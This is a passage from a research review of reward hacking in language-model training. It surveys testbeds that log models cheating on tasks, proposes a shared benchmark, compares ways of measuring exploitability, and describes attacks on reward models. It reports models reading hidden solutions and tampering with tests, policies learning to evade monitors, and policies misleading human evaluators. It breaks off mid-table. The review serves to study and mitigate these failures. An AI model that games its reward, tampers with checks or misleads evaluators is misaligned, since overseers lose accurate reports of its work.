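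### Testbeds without training

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures how often trained models cheat. It plants loopholes in 21 text games and automatically records every use of them. Across twelve models, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's confidential instructions in 60% of trials but opened a hidden solution file in only 10%.

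*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same idea to 89 programming and system-administration tasks. It placed the solution and the tests in a folder with a note saying not to explore it, and software flagged any access. With no other warning, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked in 34.5% of tasks and GLM-5.2 in 44.9%. A general instruction to avoid loopholes cut these rates to 15.9% and 25.0%, but the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. These rates are lower bounds, because the software detects only the use of planted loopholes.

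In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for unintentional flaws in five public benchmarks. They gave agents 1,860 tasks with a prompt that encouraged hacking, and found 331 (18%) that agents could pass without doing the work. Their dataset contains 3,632 successful hacking attempts, which a language-model judge and human spot checks separated from honest solutions.

| Testbed | Largest policy trained | Check on true success | Available to others | Mitigations compared |
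|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 8B | exact arithmetic | environment and code | prompts, penalties, inoculation |
| ICLR and ICML environments | 4B | full tests, physicians' answers, fact checks | environments and code | penalties, screening, inoculation, several monitors, easier problems |
| djinn | 14B by reinforcement learning, 120B by fine-tuning | secure verifier | write-up of early results | none |
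| CHERRL | 4B | clean score from a judge | environment and code | none |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | none | log of planted loopholes | environments and code | prompts |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | none | log of planted loopholes | environments and 2,225 agent traces | prompts |
| Terminal Wrench | none | judge and spot checks | 331 tasks and all traces | none |

### What is missing

Of these testbeds, only Countdown-Code and djinn have used reinforcement learning to train policies with more than 4 billion parameters, and neither went beyond 14 billion. The largest policies that learned to hack at high rates had 8 billion parameters. The testbeds that include the strongest current models only evaluate them, so they cannot show what a mitigation does during training.

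| Needed | Closest match | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Large policies under reinforcement learning | djinn, 14B | any run at 30B or more |
| Three sizes from one model family | Countdown-Code, two sizes from each of four families | a third size and a wider range |
| Gold standard for open-ended answers | CHERRL's clean score | a standard independent of the proxy's judge |
| Frozen proxies | pretrained models from Eisenstein and colleagues | finished reward models on current architectures |
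| Unseen test material | djinn's held-out exploit types | prompts and exploits that entrants cannot inspect |
| Repeated runs | ten seeds in Wong and colleagues | the same at other sizes |

### Rufus-Air as the larger rung

Open training recipes offer one way to add a larger policy. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents how a team at Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model, through eight stages using public data. The model has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, which keeps the computation per token close to that of a much smaller model. The recipe contains a stage for each track, since one stage trains on code that a program checks and the last trains against a preference reward. The team put the preference stage last to limit how long the policy could exploit its reward, which is the easiest to game.

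The initial fine-tuning stage ran on 64 machines with eight H200 GPUs each. The reinforcement learning stages used 8 to 32 machines. If those also had eight GPUs each, a day of reinforcement learning takes between 1,536 and 6,144 GPU-hours, or about $3,100 to $12,300 at the assumed price. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the full policy needs about 1,700 GB of memory. That is at least 13 H200s before counting the reward model, so a lab with four GPUs could not start the run.

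Suppose one run of the preference stage took two days on eight machines, or about 3,100 GPU-hours. Three arms with three seeds each would then take about 28,000 GPU-hours and cost about $55,000. The smallest AI for Science award from EuroHPC is 20,000 node-hours with four GPUs per node, or 80,000 GPU-hours, which is almost three times as much. Several universities applying together could realistically get this much compute.

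The starting checkpoint is harder to provide. Each arm should begin from the model just before the preference stage, but Chang and colleagues mainly offer the recipe. If Amazon does not publish that checkpoint, the maintainers would have to repeat the seven earlier stages or start from the official GLM-4.5-Air release, which its developer has already post-trained.

The recipe also lacks a gold reward. The preference stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, but the benchmark's judge is a language model that could share the reward's biases. Rufus-Air also differs in architecture from most of the small policies in existing testbeds, which use all their parameters for every token. If a ranking changed between a 14-billion-parameter model of that kind and Rufus-Air, nobody could tell whether size or architecture was responsible. The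 first release should therefore leave out the 106-billion-parameter rung, which the maintainers can add once they have a checkpoint and a compute award.

### A specification

| Component | First release |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoints | Qwen3 at 0.6B, 4B and 14B, with GPT-OSS 20B as a second family |
| Proxies for open-ended answers | reward models of three sizes, three seeds each, plus their training comparisons |
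| Proxies for tasks | flawed verifiers covering at least ten types of exploit |
| Gold standard | one public version for development and a hidden one for final scores |
| Prompts | separate training, development and hidden test sets |
| Code | one training program in a container with fixed library versions |
| Logs | every response, with its training step and all its scores |
| Reference runs | an untreated arm and a gold-trained arm, ten seeds each |
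| Maintainer | a paid engineer at an organization with no mitigation in the comparison |

Qwen3 comes in a wide range of sizes, and several existing experiments already use it. Including GPT-OSS as well guards against conclusions that hold only for Qwen, because EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS carried hacking over to new exploits much more readily than Qwen did.

Frozen proxy reward models let researchers compare mitigations that act on the policy, because every arm optimizes against the same weights. Ensembles and bias corrections change the reward model, so their developers also need the original preference comparisons and a fixed compute allowance for retraining. The allowance should also cover tuning, or an arm may win only because it was tuned with more compute.

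The testbed should hide its gold standard so that entrants can't choose their settings by the final score, as Ono and colleagues did for every method they compared. The gold standard should also differ from the proxy. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, policies trained against one judge also misled three judges that weren't used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for the training judge. In the task track, the hidden standard can be an exact check. For open-ended answers, it should be calibrated against human judgments, at least on a sample.

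Splitting the prompts at random is not enough. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and found that several use the same prompt for both a hack and an honest answer. It therefore kept identical prompts on the same side of the split, and also held out whole datasets in turn. A testbed should likewise keep some types of exploit entirely out of the public release.

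The training program should let a mitigation change only the reward, the training objective, the data or the environment. Every other setting stays fixed, so a difference between arms is less likely to come from a different batch size or a library update.

Reference runs need the most compute, but the amount is manageable. If a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy takes 40 GPU-hours and GPU time grows in proportion to size, one seed at each of the three Qwen3 sizes takes 6 + 40 + 140 = 186 GPU-hours. Two arms, two tracks and ten seeds multiply that by 40, to about 7,400 GPU-hours, or $15,000. This would take 78 days on four GPUs. GPT-OSS, gold scoring and failed runs would add to the total, so doubling the budget is safer.

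With these 120 runs, researchers could compare new and old methods against the same baseline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports hack rates below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Its method penalizes changes in how the policy predicts the text of the prompt. Without common reference runs, nobody can say whether this method does better than the monitors of Wong and colleagues.

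Storing every response takes little space. With 256 responses per step, as in Wong and colleagues' setup, a 400-step run produces about 100,000 responses. At 4 kilobytes each, the responses from all the reference runs fit in about 50 gigabytes. With the responses saved, researchers could rescore old runs when somebody proposes a better measure, or use them as the reference runs that a simulator such as SimHack needs.

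But the logs would also contain thousands of successful hacks, and Khalifa and colleagues showed that fewer than 200 such examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to prime some models to hack. If the logs end up in future training data, they could make future models more likely to hack. Quan and colleagues encrypted one sensitive part of their collection to limit direct exposure. The testbed's maintainer should encrypt all hacking transcripts and give researchers the key on request.

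The maintainer's salary would probably cost more than the reference runs. The job includes rerunning submitted methods on the hidden prompts, fixing broken tasks and publishing numbered versions. As an example of the workload, Terminal Bench's developers revised 28 of its 89 tasks after users reviewed the benchmark.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Khalifa and colleagues argue that artificial loopholes defeat the purpose of a realistic testbed, and they built theirs around write access to the tests because companies have documented that weakness in real training. Their concern is reasonable because a method that works against a planted flaw may do nothing against the flaws in real graders.

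Terminal Wrench, a collection of natural flaws by Bercovich and colleagues, can be used to estimate how much planted flaws leave out. The two planted loopholes in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench let an agent read the solution or the tests. In Terminal Wrench, reading the verifier or an answer key played a part in 529 of 3,632 hacks, or about 15%. The most common category, with 2,243 hacks, was code that passed the tests without doing real work. The prompt asked for hacks, so the proportions in ordinary training may differ.

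Hack rates also depend heavily on which flaw is available. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared four models. GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the researchers' own tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions. All four models hacked at least 78% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and no more than 2% of the tasks in a third benchmark, EvilGenie.

Priming a policy with examples of cheating adds another artificial element. In Countdown-Code, the policy that had seen hacks during fine-tuning tampered with the test file in nearly every hack, while one that learned to hack without such examples always changed the puzzle. Testing a mitigation only on the primed policy would test it against an exploit that the policy's training data had suggested.

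Unlike natural flaws, planted flaws still give an exact record of when the policy used them. The testbed should use planted flaws for the main comparison, then repeat the best two or three methods on a sample of natural flaws. If the methods rank in the same order, the planted flaws were a fair substitute. If the order changes, the natural result should count for more, even though its hack labels are less certain.

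The planted flaws can also be more realistic. Natural biases in reward models often start from a feature that correlates with better answers, as length does in many preference datasets. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy exploited biases of this kind soonest. The testbed should therefore include biases with odds ratios above 1 and bonuses much smaller than half the clean scale, though bonuses that small would take more training steps to produce a clear effect.

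### Overfitting and age

Once a testbed is public, researchers tune their methods to it, even without meaning to. Chance alone can also make one method look best. If twenty equally good mitigations each get five seeds, the highest average score will overstate that method's true performance by about 0.84 standard deviations of the seed variation, because the largest of twenty random draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The maintainer should rerun the leading methods with new seeds on the hidden prompts and publish those scores instead of the original ones.

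Public prompts also end up in training data. When Chang and colleagues screened their fine-tuning data, they removed 3,321 examples that overlapped with Terminal Bench 2.0, all from one synthetic collection. Later starting checkpoints may therefore have been trained on the testbed's prompts. The maintainer can replace part of the hidden set every year and compare scores on old and new prompts. If a method does much better on the old prompts, it has probably overfitted.

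A testbed's models go out of date faster than its tasks. Roth and Efroni worked on both hack-verifiable testbeds within a few months in 2026, but only one of the five models in the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among the twelve in the first. Their method of planting and logging loopholes carried over easily to the second testbed, and a script can now apply it to any task in the same format.

A testbed can handle this by keeping its old checkpoints and adding a new one every year. The maintainer would run the untreated baseline and the two best mitigations on the new checkpoint with five seeds each. For a 14-billion-parameter policy in one track, that takes 15 runs and about 2,100 GPU-hours. If the methods rank in the same order each year, older results remain useful. If the order changes, developers should stop relying on the old ranking, and they could use the date of the change to identify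 which published results need repeating.

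## How should exploitability be measured so that results can be compared?

Groups that share a testbed use the same policies, rewards and prompts, but they can still report different measurements. One may report the highest gold reward a policy reached, another the gold reward at the end of training, and another the share of responses that a detector flagged as hacks. These numbers can't be converted into each other, and two mitigations can rank in opposite orders on the same runs depending on which number is used.

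### From yes or no to an amount

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) and J_gold(π) for the average proxy and gold reward of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_gold(π) > J_gold(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the gold reward.

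In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns half the true reward.

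The robot has only eight policies because it either cleans each room or doesn't, whereas a language model chooses its words with probabilities that can take any value. For the set of all such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. No learned reward model will meet that condition, even if it is ensembled or bias-corrected. The definition therefore classifies every mitigation as hackable, just like the untreated baseline. Skalse and colleagues call the definition conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization.

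Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. Some mitigations could pass this test, but one that improved the final gold reward from −2 to −0.1 would get no credit if that was still below the reference policy's reward. Real training runs also stop long before they reach the policy that maximizes the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent plans with a faulty model of its environment. It adds a tolerance ε to the definition and derives how far ahead the agent can plan without exceeding that tolerance.

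To be useful for ranking mitigations, a measure of exploitability must specify an optimizer and its budget, and give an amount. Here, exploitability is the gold reward that an optimizer with a stated budget loses, or fails to gain, by optimizing a given proxy. Let G(t) and P(t) be the gold and proxy reward gained over the starting policy after the optimizer has spent budget t. Let T be the full budget, and G*(T) the gold reward gained by a run that spends T optimizing the gold reward directly.

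| Measure | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy–gold gap | P(t) − G(t) | both scores on one scale |
| Peak | highest G(t), and the t where it occurs | a run that continues past the peak |
| Loss from the peak | highest G(t) − G(T) | the same run |
| Share of attainable gain | G(T) / G*(T) | an extra run trained on the gold reward |
| Benchmark accuracy | share of test prompts on which the proxy prefers the right answer | scoring a fixed set of answers |
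| Hack rate | hacks / responses | a reliable detector |
| Attack success | share of prompts with an answer the proxy rates high and the gold standard rates low | a training run against each reward model |
| Tail excess | average gold reward of the proxy's top-scored answers − average of all answers | gold labels for many answers per prompt |

### One pair of curves, several verdicts

The gap between proxy and gold scores is easy to misread because a mitigation can change it without changing any response. For example, a bias correction that subtracts points for length lowers the proxy score and so shrinks the gap. A KL penalty can widen the gap, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs. Gao and colleagues also had to rescale their proxies before they could compare the two scores. The gap is still useful for tracking one run against one frozen proxy.

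Gold reward has no such problem, but the result depends on the KL divergence at which experimenters measure it. The baseline from the earlier best-of-n example has R = d(1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a hypothetical mitigation has R = d(0.9 − 0.15d).

| Draws per prompt | d | Baseline | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
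| 150 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The baseline scores higher below d = 2 and the mitigation scores higher above it, so the number of draws decides which arm wins, as in the earlier example. The baseline's peak score is 1.25 and the mitigation's is 1.35.

Averaging over the whole curve doesn't remove the problem. From d = 0 to d = 3, the average gold reward is 0.9 for both arms. If the experiment stops earlier, the baseline has the higher average, and if it stops later, the mitigation does.

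Loss from the peak can also mislead when it is zero. At 32 draws it is zero for both arms because neither curve has started to fall. It is also zero for a mitigation that stops the policy from learning anything, so it means little unless the peak height is reported with it.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measure the share of attainable gain, which they call the normalised drop ratio. They train one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward with identical settings, then divide the first policy's gold gain by the second's. A ratio of 1 means the proxy did no harm, and a negative ratio means the policy ended up worse than it started. The ratio allows comparisons between tasks with different scales, but it can fall while responses improve. If gold scores follow a normal distribution, choosing the best of 32 responses by gold score gains 2.07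 standard deviations, so the baseline in the table, with a gold reward of 1.08, gets 52% of what is attainable. At 1,400 draws the baseline's gold reward rises to 1.25, but the attainable gain rises to 3.34, so the share falls to 37%. The ratio should therefore be used only to compare arms at the same budget.

The number a developer needs depends on whether they can measure gold reward during training. A developer who can will stop at the peak, so the mitigation's benefit to them is 0.10. One who can't will stop at a fixed budget and needs to know the benefit there and how far that budget is from the peak. Publishing the whole curve gives both developers what they need.

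### Why KL cannot compare optimizers

KL divergence works as the horizontal axis in the example because both arms use best-of-n. It doesn't work when the optimizers differ, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the previous policy, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With best-of-n, KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

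KL also counts every change in the policy's responses, whether or not it affects their quality. Suppose a policy opens its responses with one of eight equally likely phrases, and training makes it always use the same one. That change adds log 8, or about 2.1 nats, which is about as much as choosing the best of 21 draws, but the responses are no better or worse. Small drifts also add up over a response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response accumulates 5 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 400 draws.

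A harmful change can require much less KL. A policy that goes from answering a yes-or-no question correctly half the time to getting it wrong 99% of the time has moved only 0.64 nats. So an optimizer that reaches a given gold loss at low KL isn't necessarily more dangerous, and a mitigation that keeps KL low doesn't necessarily prevent much harm.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. This comparison works only when the arms share a proxy, which excludes arms that use ensembles, bias corrections or retrained reward models. Compute can be compared across all arms, so experimenters should plot gold reward against GPU-hours, name the type of GPU and include the mitigation's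 own overhead. They should also log KL to compare runs that share an optimizer and starting policy.

### Benchmarks that need no training

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers and takes very little compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. At the rate Coste and colleagues estimated for generating and scoring responses with small models, its roughly 7,500 answers would take less than half an hour on one GPU.

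Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations from two parts, a set of 16,038 human votes and a set of 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which a program checked for correctness. For the second part, they plot a best-of-K curve and report its highest point and its value at K = 32. The difference between these is the loss from the peak. On a coding benchmark, many reward models passed their peak within 32 draws. But 32 draws is only 2.5 nats, and neither curve in the worked example has started to fall by then.

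Several groups have tested whether such scores predict what happens after optimization. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of 8 billion parameters on data with different shares of flipped labels, and each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and its policy's share of the attainable gain was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Kendall's τ, which they also report, implies that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% under PPO, where guessing gives 50%. Calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, barely predicted the gain (0.17 and 0.06). Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation only from 0.64 to at most 0.69.

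Accuracy was least useful for predicting overoptimization. With one model as the gold standard, gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n for any proxy. With another, it fell for nearly all of them, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. The ten proxies also shared an architecture and differed only in random label noise. Reward models that have learned different biases from their data could be harder to predict.

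| Test | Under best-of-n | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 10 reward models | rank correlation 0.75 | rank correlation 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues, 113 and 17 reward models | correlation 0.87 | weak signal at the low end, then a plateau |
| Frick and colleagues, top reward models on the older RewardBench | not part of this comparison | negative correlation with human votes |

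In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy because their base model differed from the policy's. Scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly related to policy quality. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any decline after the peak. Their PPO results therefore show which reward models can train a good policy, but give little evidence about which ones a policy can exploit.

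Frick and colleagues used the strongest test of the three. They trained policies with selected reward models, then had users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, vote on the policies' responses. Given their results and Raychev and colleagues' finding that the more accurate judges produced worse policies when used for training, a benchmark can screen out poor reward models before policy training, but it should not be used to rank the ones that remain.

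### Counting hacks

The hack rate suits tasks with a checkable result. Software can count the use of planted flaws exactly, but other hacks need a detector, and its errors distort comparisons. If the detector catches a share s of real hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest responses, then

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If a detector catches 80% of hacks (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 5% of other outputs (f = 0.05), a true hacking rate of 10% is measured as 12.5% and a true rate of 2% as 6.5%. A mitigation that removes four-fifths of the hacking therefore appears to remove only about half.

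The error can also go the other way, because training changes how the hacks look. The policies in Wong and colleagues' experiments learned to get past their monitors. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during training, an unchanged true rate of 10% is measured as 8.5%, and a useless mitigation seems to help. Experimenters can correct for this by hand-labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses at several checkpoints, estimating s and f for each arm, and solving for the true rate.

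Even an exact hack rate doesn't measure how much hacking lowers gold reward. A policy can tamper with the tests on a problem it would have solved anyway, or on one it could never solve, and neither reduces that reward. Papers should always report the true success rate alongside the hack rate.

### Training an attacker

Ordinary training may miss a reward model's worst errors because it isn't looking for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to look for them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂. For each response the attacker receives

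R₁ − λ·R₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to that prompt. λ is usually above 1, and the constant C is large enough that responses below the threshold always get less reward than those above it. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that get high scores from the target and very low scores from the second model.

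In the synthetic test, the target had 8 billion parameters and the gold model 70 billion. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above the starting policy's average and the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, using the most promising of four attempts on each. A policy trained against the same target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3%. Ordinary overoptimization therefore reveals only a small part of what a stronger optimizer could exploit. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against public reward models of up to 340 billion parameters.

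The standard errors in this test measure how much the result depends on the prompts sampled, but not how much it would vary across training runs of the attacker. For the overoptimized policy, the 7.6% success rate under a looser criterion has a standard error of 2.34 points, which is exactly what sampling 128 prompts would give.

Adv-RM also can't find an error that two reward models share, because it searches for disagreement between them. Shared errors limit ensembles too, so an ensemble could look safe under this attack because its remaining errors are ones the attack can't find.

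Different attacks can also give opposite verdicts. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. One of their attacks adds up to 100 tokens to a flawed solution and adjusts them to raise the score. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, it had these effects:

| Process reward model | Average score before | Score after the attack |
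|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The Qwen model is immune by this measure, but it failed too when Tiwari and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning on the process rewards alone. The policy trained on it learned to avoid mistakes by writing very little, with almost no reasoning. Policies trained on the Skywork model learned to write elaborate but faulty arguments. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

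That last figure needs a baseline, because the policies had 1.5 billion parameters and would probably solve few competition problems under any reward. Training a comparison policy on the gold reward would show how much of the failure comes from the process reward model.

### Reading only the top scores

An audit can also skip training and examine the responses a reward model rates highest. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) rank the responses to each prompt by proxy score. Let u be a response's position in this ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and Q(u) the average gold reward at that position. The expected gold reward of best-of-N is then the integral of Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) over all positions. At N = 64, half of the selected responses come from the top 1.1% of scores, which barely affect the reward model's average accuracy.

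The tail excess is the average gold reward of the fraction of responses that the proxy scores highest, minus the average gold reward of all responses. A negative value means these responses are worse than average. The tail excess depends on the proxy scores only through their order, so rescaling them can't change it.

Normally distributed noise of constant size only shrinks the gold gain. Gui and colleagues show that heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme errors more often, eventually brings the gold reward back to the starting average as N grows. Normal noise can push the gold reward below that average if the noise is largest on bad responses. This happened in one of their simulations although the proxy ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

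In a test on mathematics problems, a reward model that saw the answers without the questions gave the highest correctness at 4 draws, and correctness was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Among the top 1% of answers by its score, correctness was 3.1 points below average. When the same model also saw the questions, correctness in the top 1% was 5.4 points above average and did not decline significantly with more draws. Such failures were rare in public data from five kinds of task, and all of them were in code generation. The tail excess predicted where a cap on N would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, and Gui and colleagues don't claim that it replaces accuracy.

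A tail audit can miss rare flaws. A flaw in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until about 1,000 responses are drawn, so a pool of 32 is too small to reveal it. The audit also needs many labels. The mathematics test used 256 responses for each of 500 problems, and a program could check all 128,000. At $1 per human judgment, the same audit of open-ended answers would cost $128,000.

### A minimum report

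Each of these measures misses something, but groups could compare their results if they all reported the same short set. The table assumes the measures are computed using the testbed's hidden prompts and gold standard.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Attacker | name and version, code, training steps, GPU-hours per arm including tuning |
| Gold curve | gold and proxy reward at ten or more checkpoints, evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute |
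| Peak and final values | the peak checkpoint chosen on development prompts and scored on test prompts, and the value at the full budget |
| Transfer | attacks found on each reward model, scored by the others |
| Uncertainty | intervals over seeds for every difference between arms |

The methods allowed to the attacker should depend on what the mitigation controls. If the mitigation changes the reward model, the attacker can use any method to raise the score. If it restricts training, as a KL penalty or early stopping does, the restriction has to stay on during the attack, because a developer would keep it on too.

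If the gold reward is still rising at the last checkpoint, the group should report that it found no peak within the budget.

If a mitigated reward model resists an attacker trained against it, either the mitigation removed the errors or the attacker failed to find them. The transfer test checks for the second case by using the mitigated model to score bad responses found by attacking the untreated model. If it still scores them highly, the errors remain and the direct attack missed them. The test needs no new training because the responses are already saved. Bukharin and colleagues used a policy to generate attacks, and those responses would suit this test. Transfer between prompts is also worth checking. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, tokens tuned on the 2024 competition raised the small Skywork model's score on the 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92.

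Confidence intervals matter because the differences are small. In the worked example, the peaks differ by 0.10. If the peak varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, five seeds per arm give a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.05 to 0.25, which includes zero and leaves the comparison undecided. Ten seeds per arm give about 0.01 to 0.19, which excludes zero.

At 40 GPU-hours per run, attacking six arms with five seeds each takes 1,200 GPU-hours, or 12.5 days on four GPUs. Ten seeds per arm would double both figures.

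### Keeping the attacker current

Comparing results requires a fixed attack, but a fixed attack becomes easier to beat once reward models are trained against it. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the preference data, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Some of the improvement extended beyond that attack, since ordinary training could then run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. But a model's resistance to an attack it was trained on is weak evidence that it will resist other attacks.

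Tuning a mitigation against a public attacker has the same effect, but more slowly. Policies also get stronger, and an attacker based on a model from 2025 may miss exploits that a newer policy finds during ordinary training.

The testbed's maintainer should update the attacker, because groups that submit mitigations benefit when it is weak. The maintainer could freeze the attacker for a year and replace it when the new starting checkpoint arrives. Anyone could submit new attacks, including groups without a mitigation, and the maintainer would give credit for each one that breaks a leading method. Entrants should also spend the same attack budget trying to break their own method and publish the result, since they know best where it is weak.

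Old attackers should stay in the set, because a new mitigation might reintroduce a vulnerability that an earlier one fixed. The maintainer would report each arm's result against every attacker and rank the arms by their worst results. Adding attackers can lower these worst-case scores but never raise them, so a ranking is valid only among methods tested against the same set. The maintainer's yearly reruns should therefore use every attacker in the set.

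## How many human judgments are needed, and can groups pool them?

For open-ended answers, the gold reward is meant to represent what people want, but most studies of overoptimization use a large reward model instead and collect no human judgments. Their results are valid only to the extent that this model agrees with people.

### Why a model usually plays the human

Cost is the main reason not to rely on human judgments, as it was for Gao and colleagues. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that people cannot give numerical scores quickly enough to follow a run while it trains. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adds that human labels may shift when the group of annotators changes between batches.

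A gold model avoids these problems, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may not behave like people, partly because the errors of different reward models are correlated. Suppose the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers. Training makes the answers longer and both scores rise, so the experiment shows an improvement even though a reader would see padding. A mitigation that removes the length bias then lowers the gold score and looks harmful. Yang and colleagues guarded against such errors by having GPT-4 judge the same policies. They counted a policy as hacked if its gold score rose while GPT-4's rating fell, which misses errors that the two models share.

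A gold model is also more consistent than people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8, so about one judgment in five would not match the person's actual preference. The sample is small, but this error rate is close to the 25% of labels that Coste and colleagues flipped at random to imitate noisy raters.

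Random flips leave out the more serious problem, that labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to give them what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. A gold model treats those choices as the truth, so the usual design cannot detect this second source of overoptimization. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a robot hand trained on human ratings of flat video images. It learned to move into the raters' line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, because the raters could not tell the difference on the screen.

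### A test with GPT-4o in place of people

Few papers on mitigations have gone beyond the synthetic setup, but Dai and colleagues tried to. Their method, BSPO, is the rival mitigation that Ono and colleagues tested. It lowers the estimated value of any token that would be unlikely in the reward model's training data, which discourages responses the reward model cannot score reliably.

Their main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model. For what they call a non-synthetic setting, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, then trained policies against it with ordinary PPO, with BSPO and with an ensemble that takes the lowest score. GPT-4o, standing in for people, compared the checkpoints at steps 79 and 158. These are the win rates against the starting policy:

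| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Dai and colleagues discuss these numbers as human evaluation, although no person judged the responses. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the judge is closely related to the model whose preferences the proxy learned.

The sample was probably small as well. Most of the published win rates are multiples of 1/504, which would fit 252 prompts judged twice each. If so, each rate has a standard error of two to three percentage points. BSPO's advantage over the starting policy is much larger than that error, but the decline under PPO, which the paper describes as severe, is not. In a direct comparison, the later PPO checkpoint beat the earlier one 47.4% of the time, which could easily happen by chance if the two were equally good. The experiment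 supports BSPO as a training method but doesn't show that the untreated policy overoptimized.

### People can be gamed too

Replacing the gold model with real people would not remove the second source of overoptimization. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known right answers, programming and answering questions about long passages. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to decide whether responses were correct, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from a policy before or after training.

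| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
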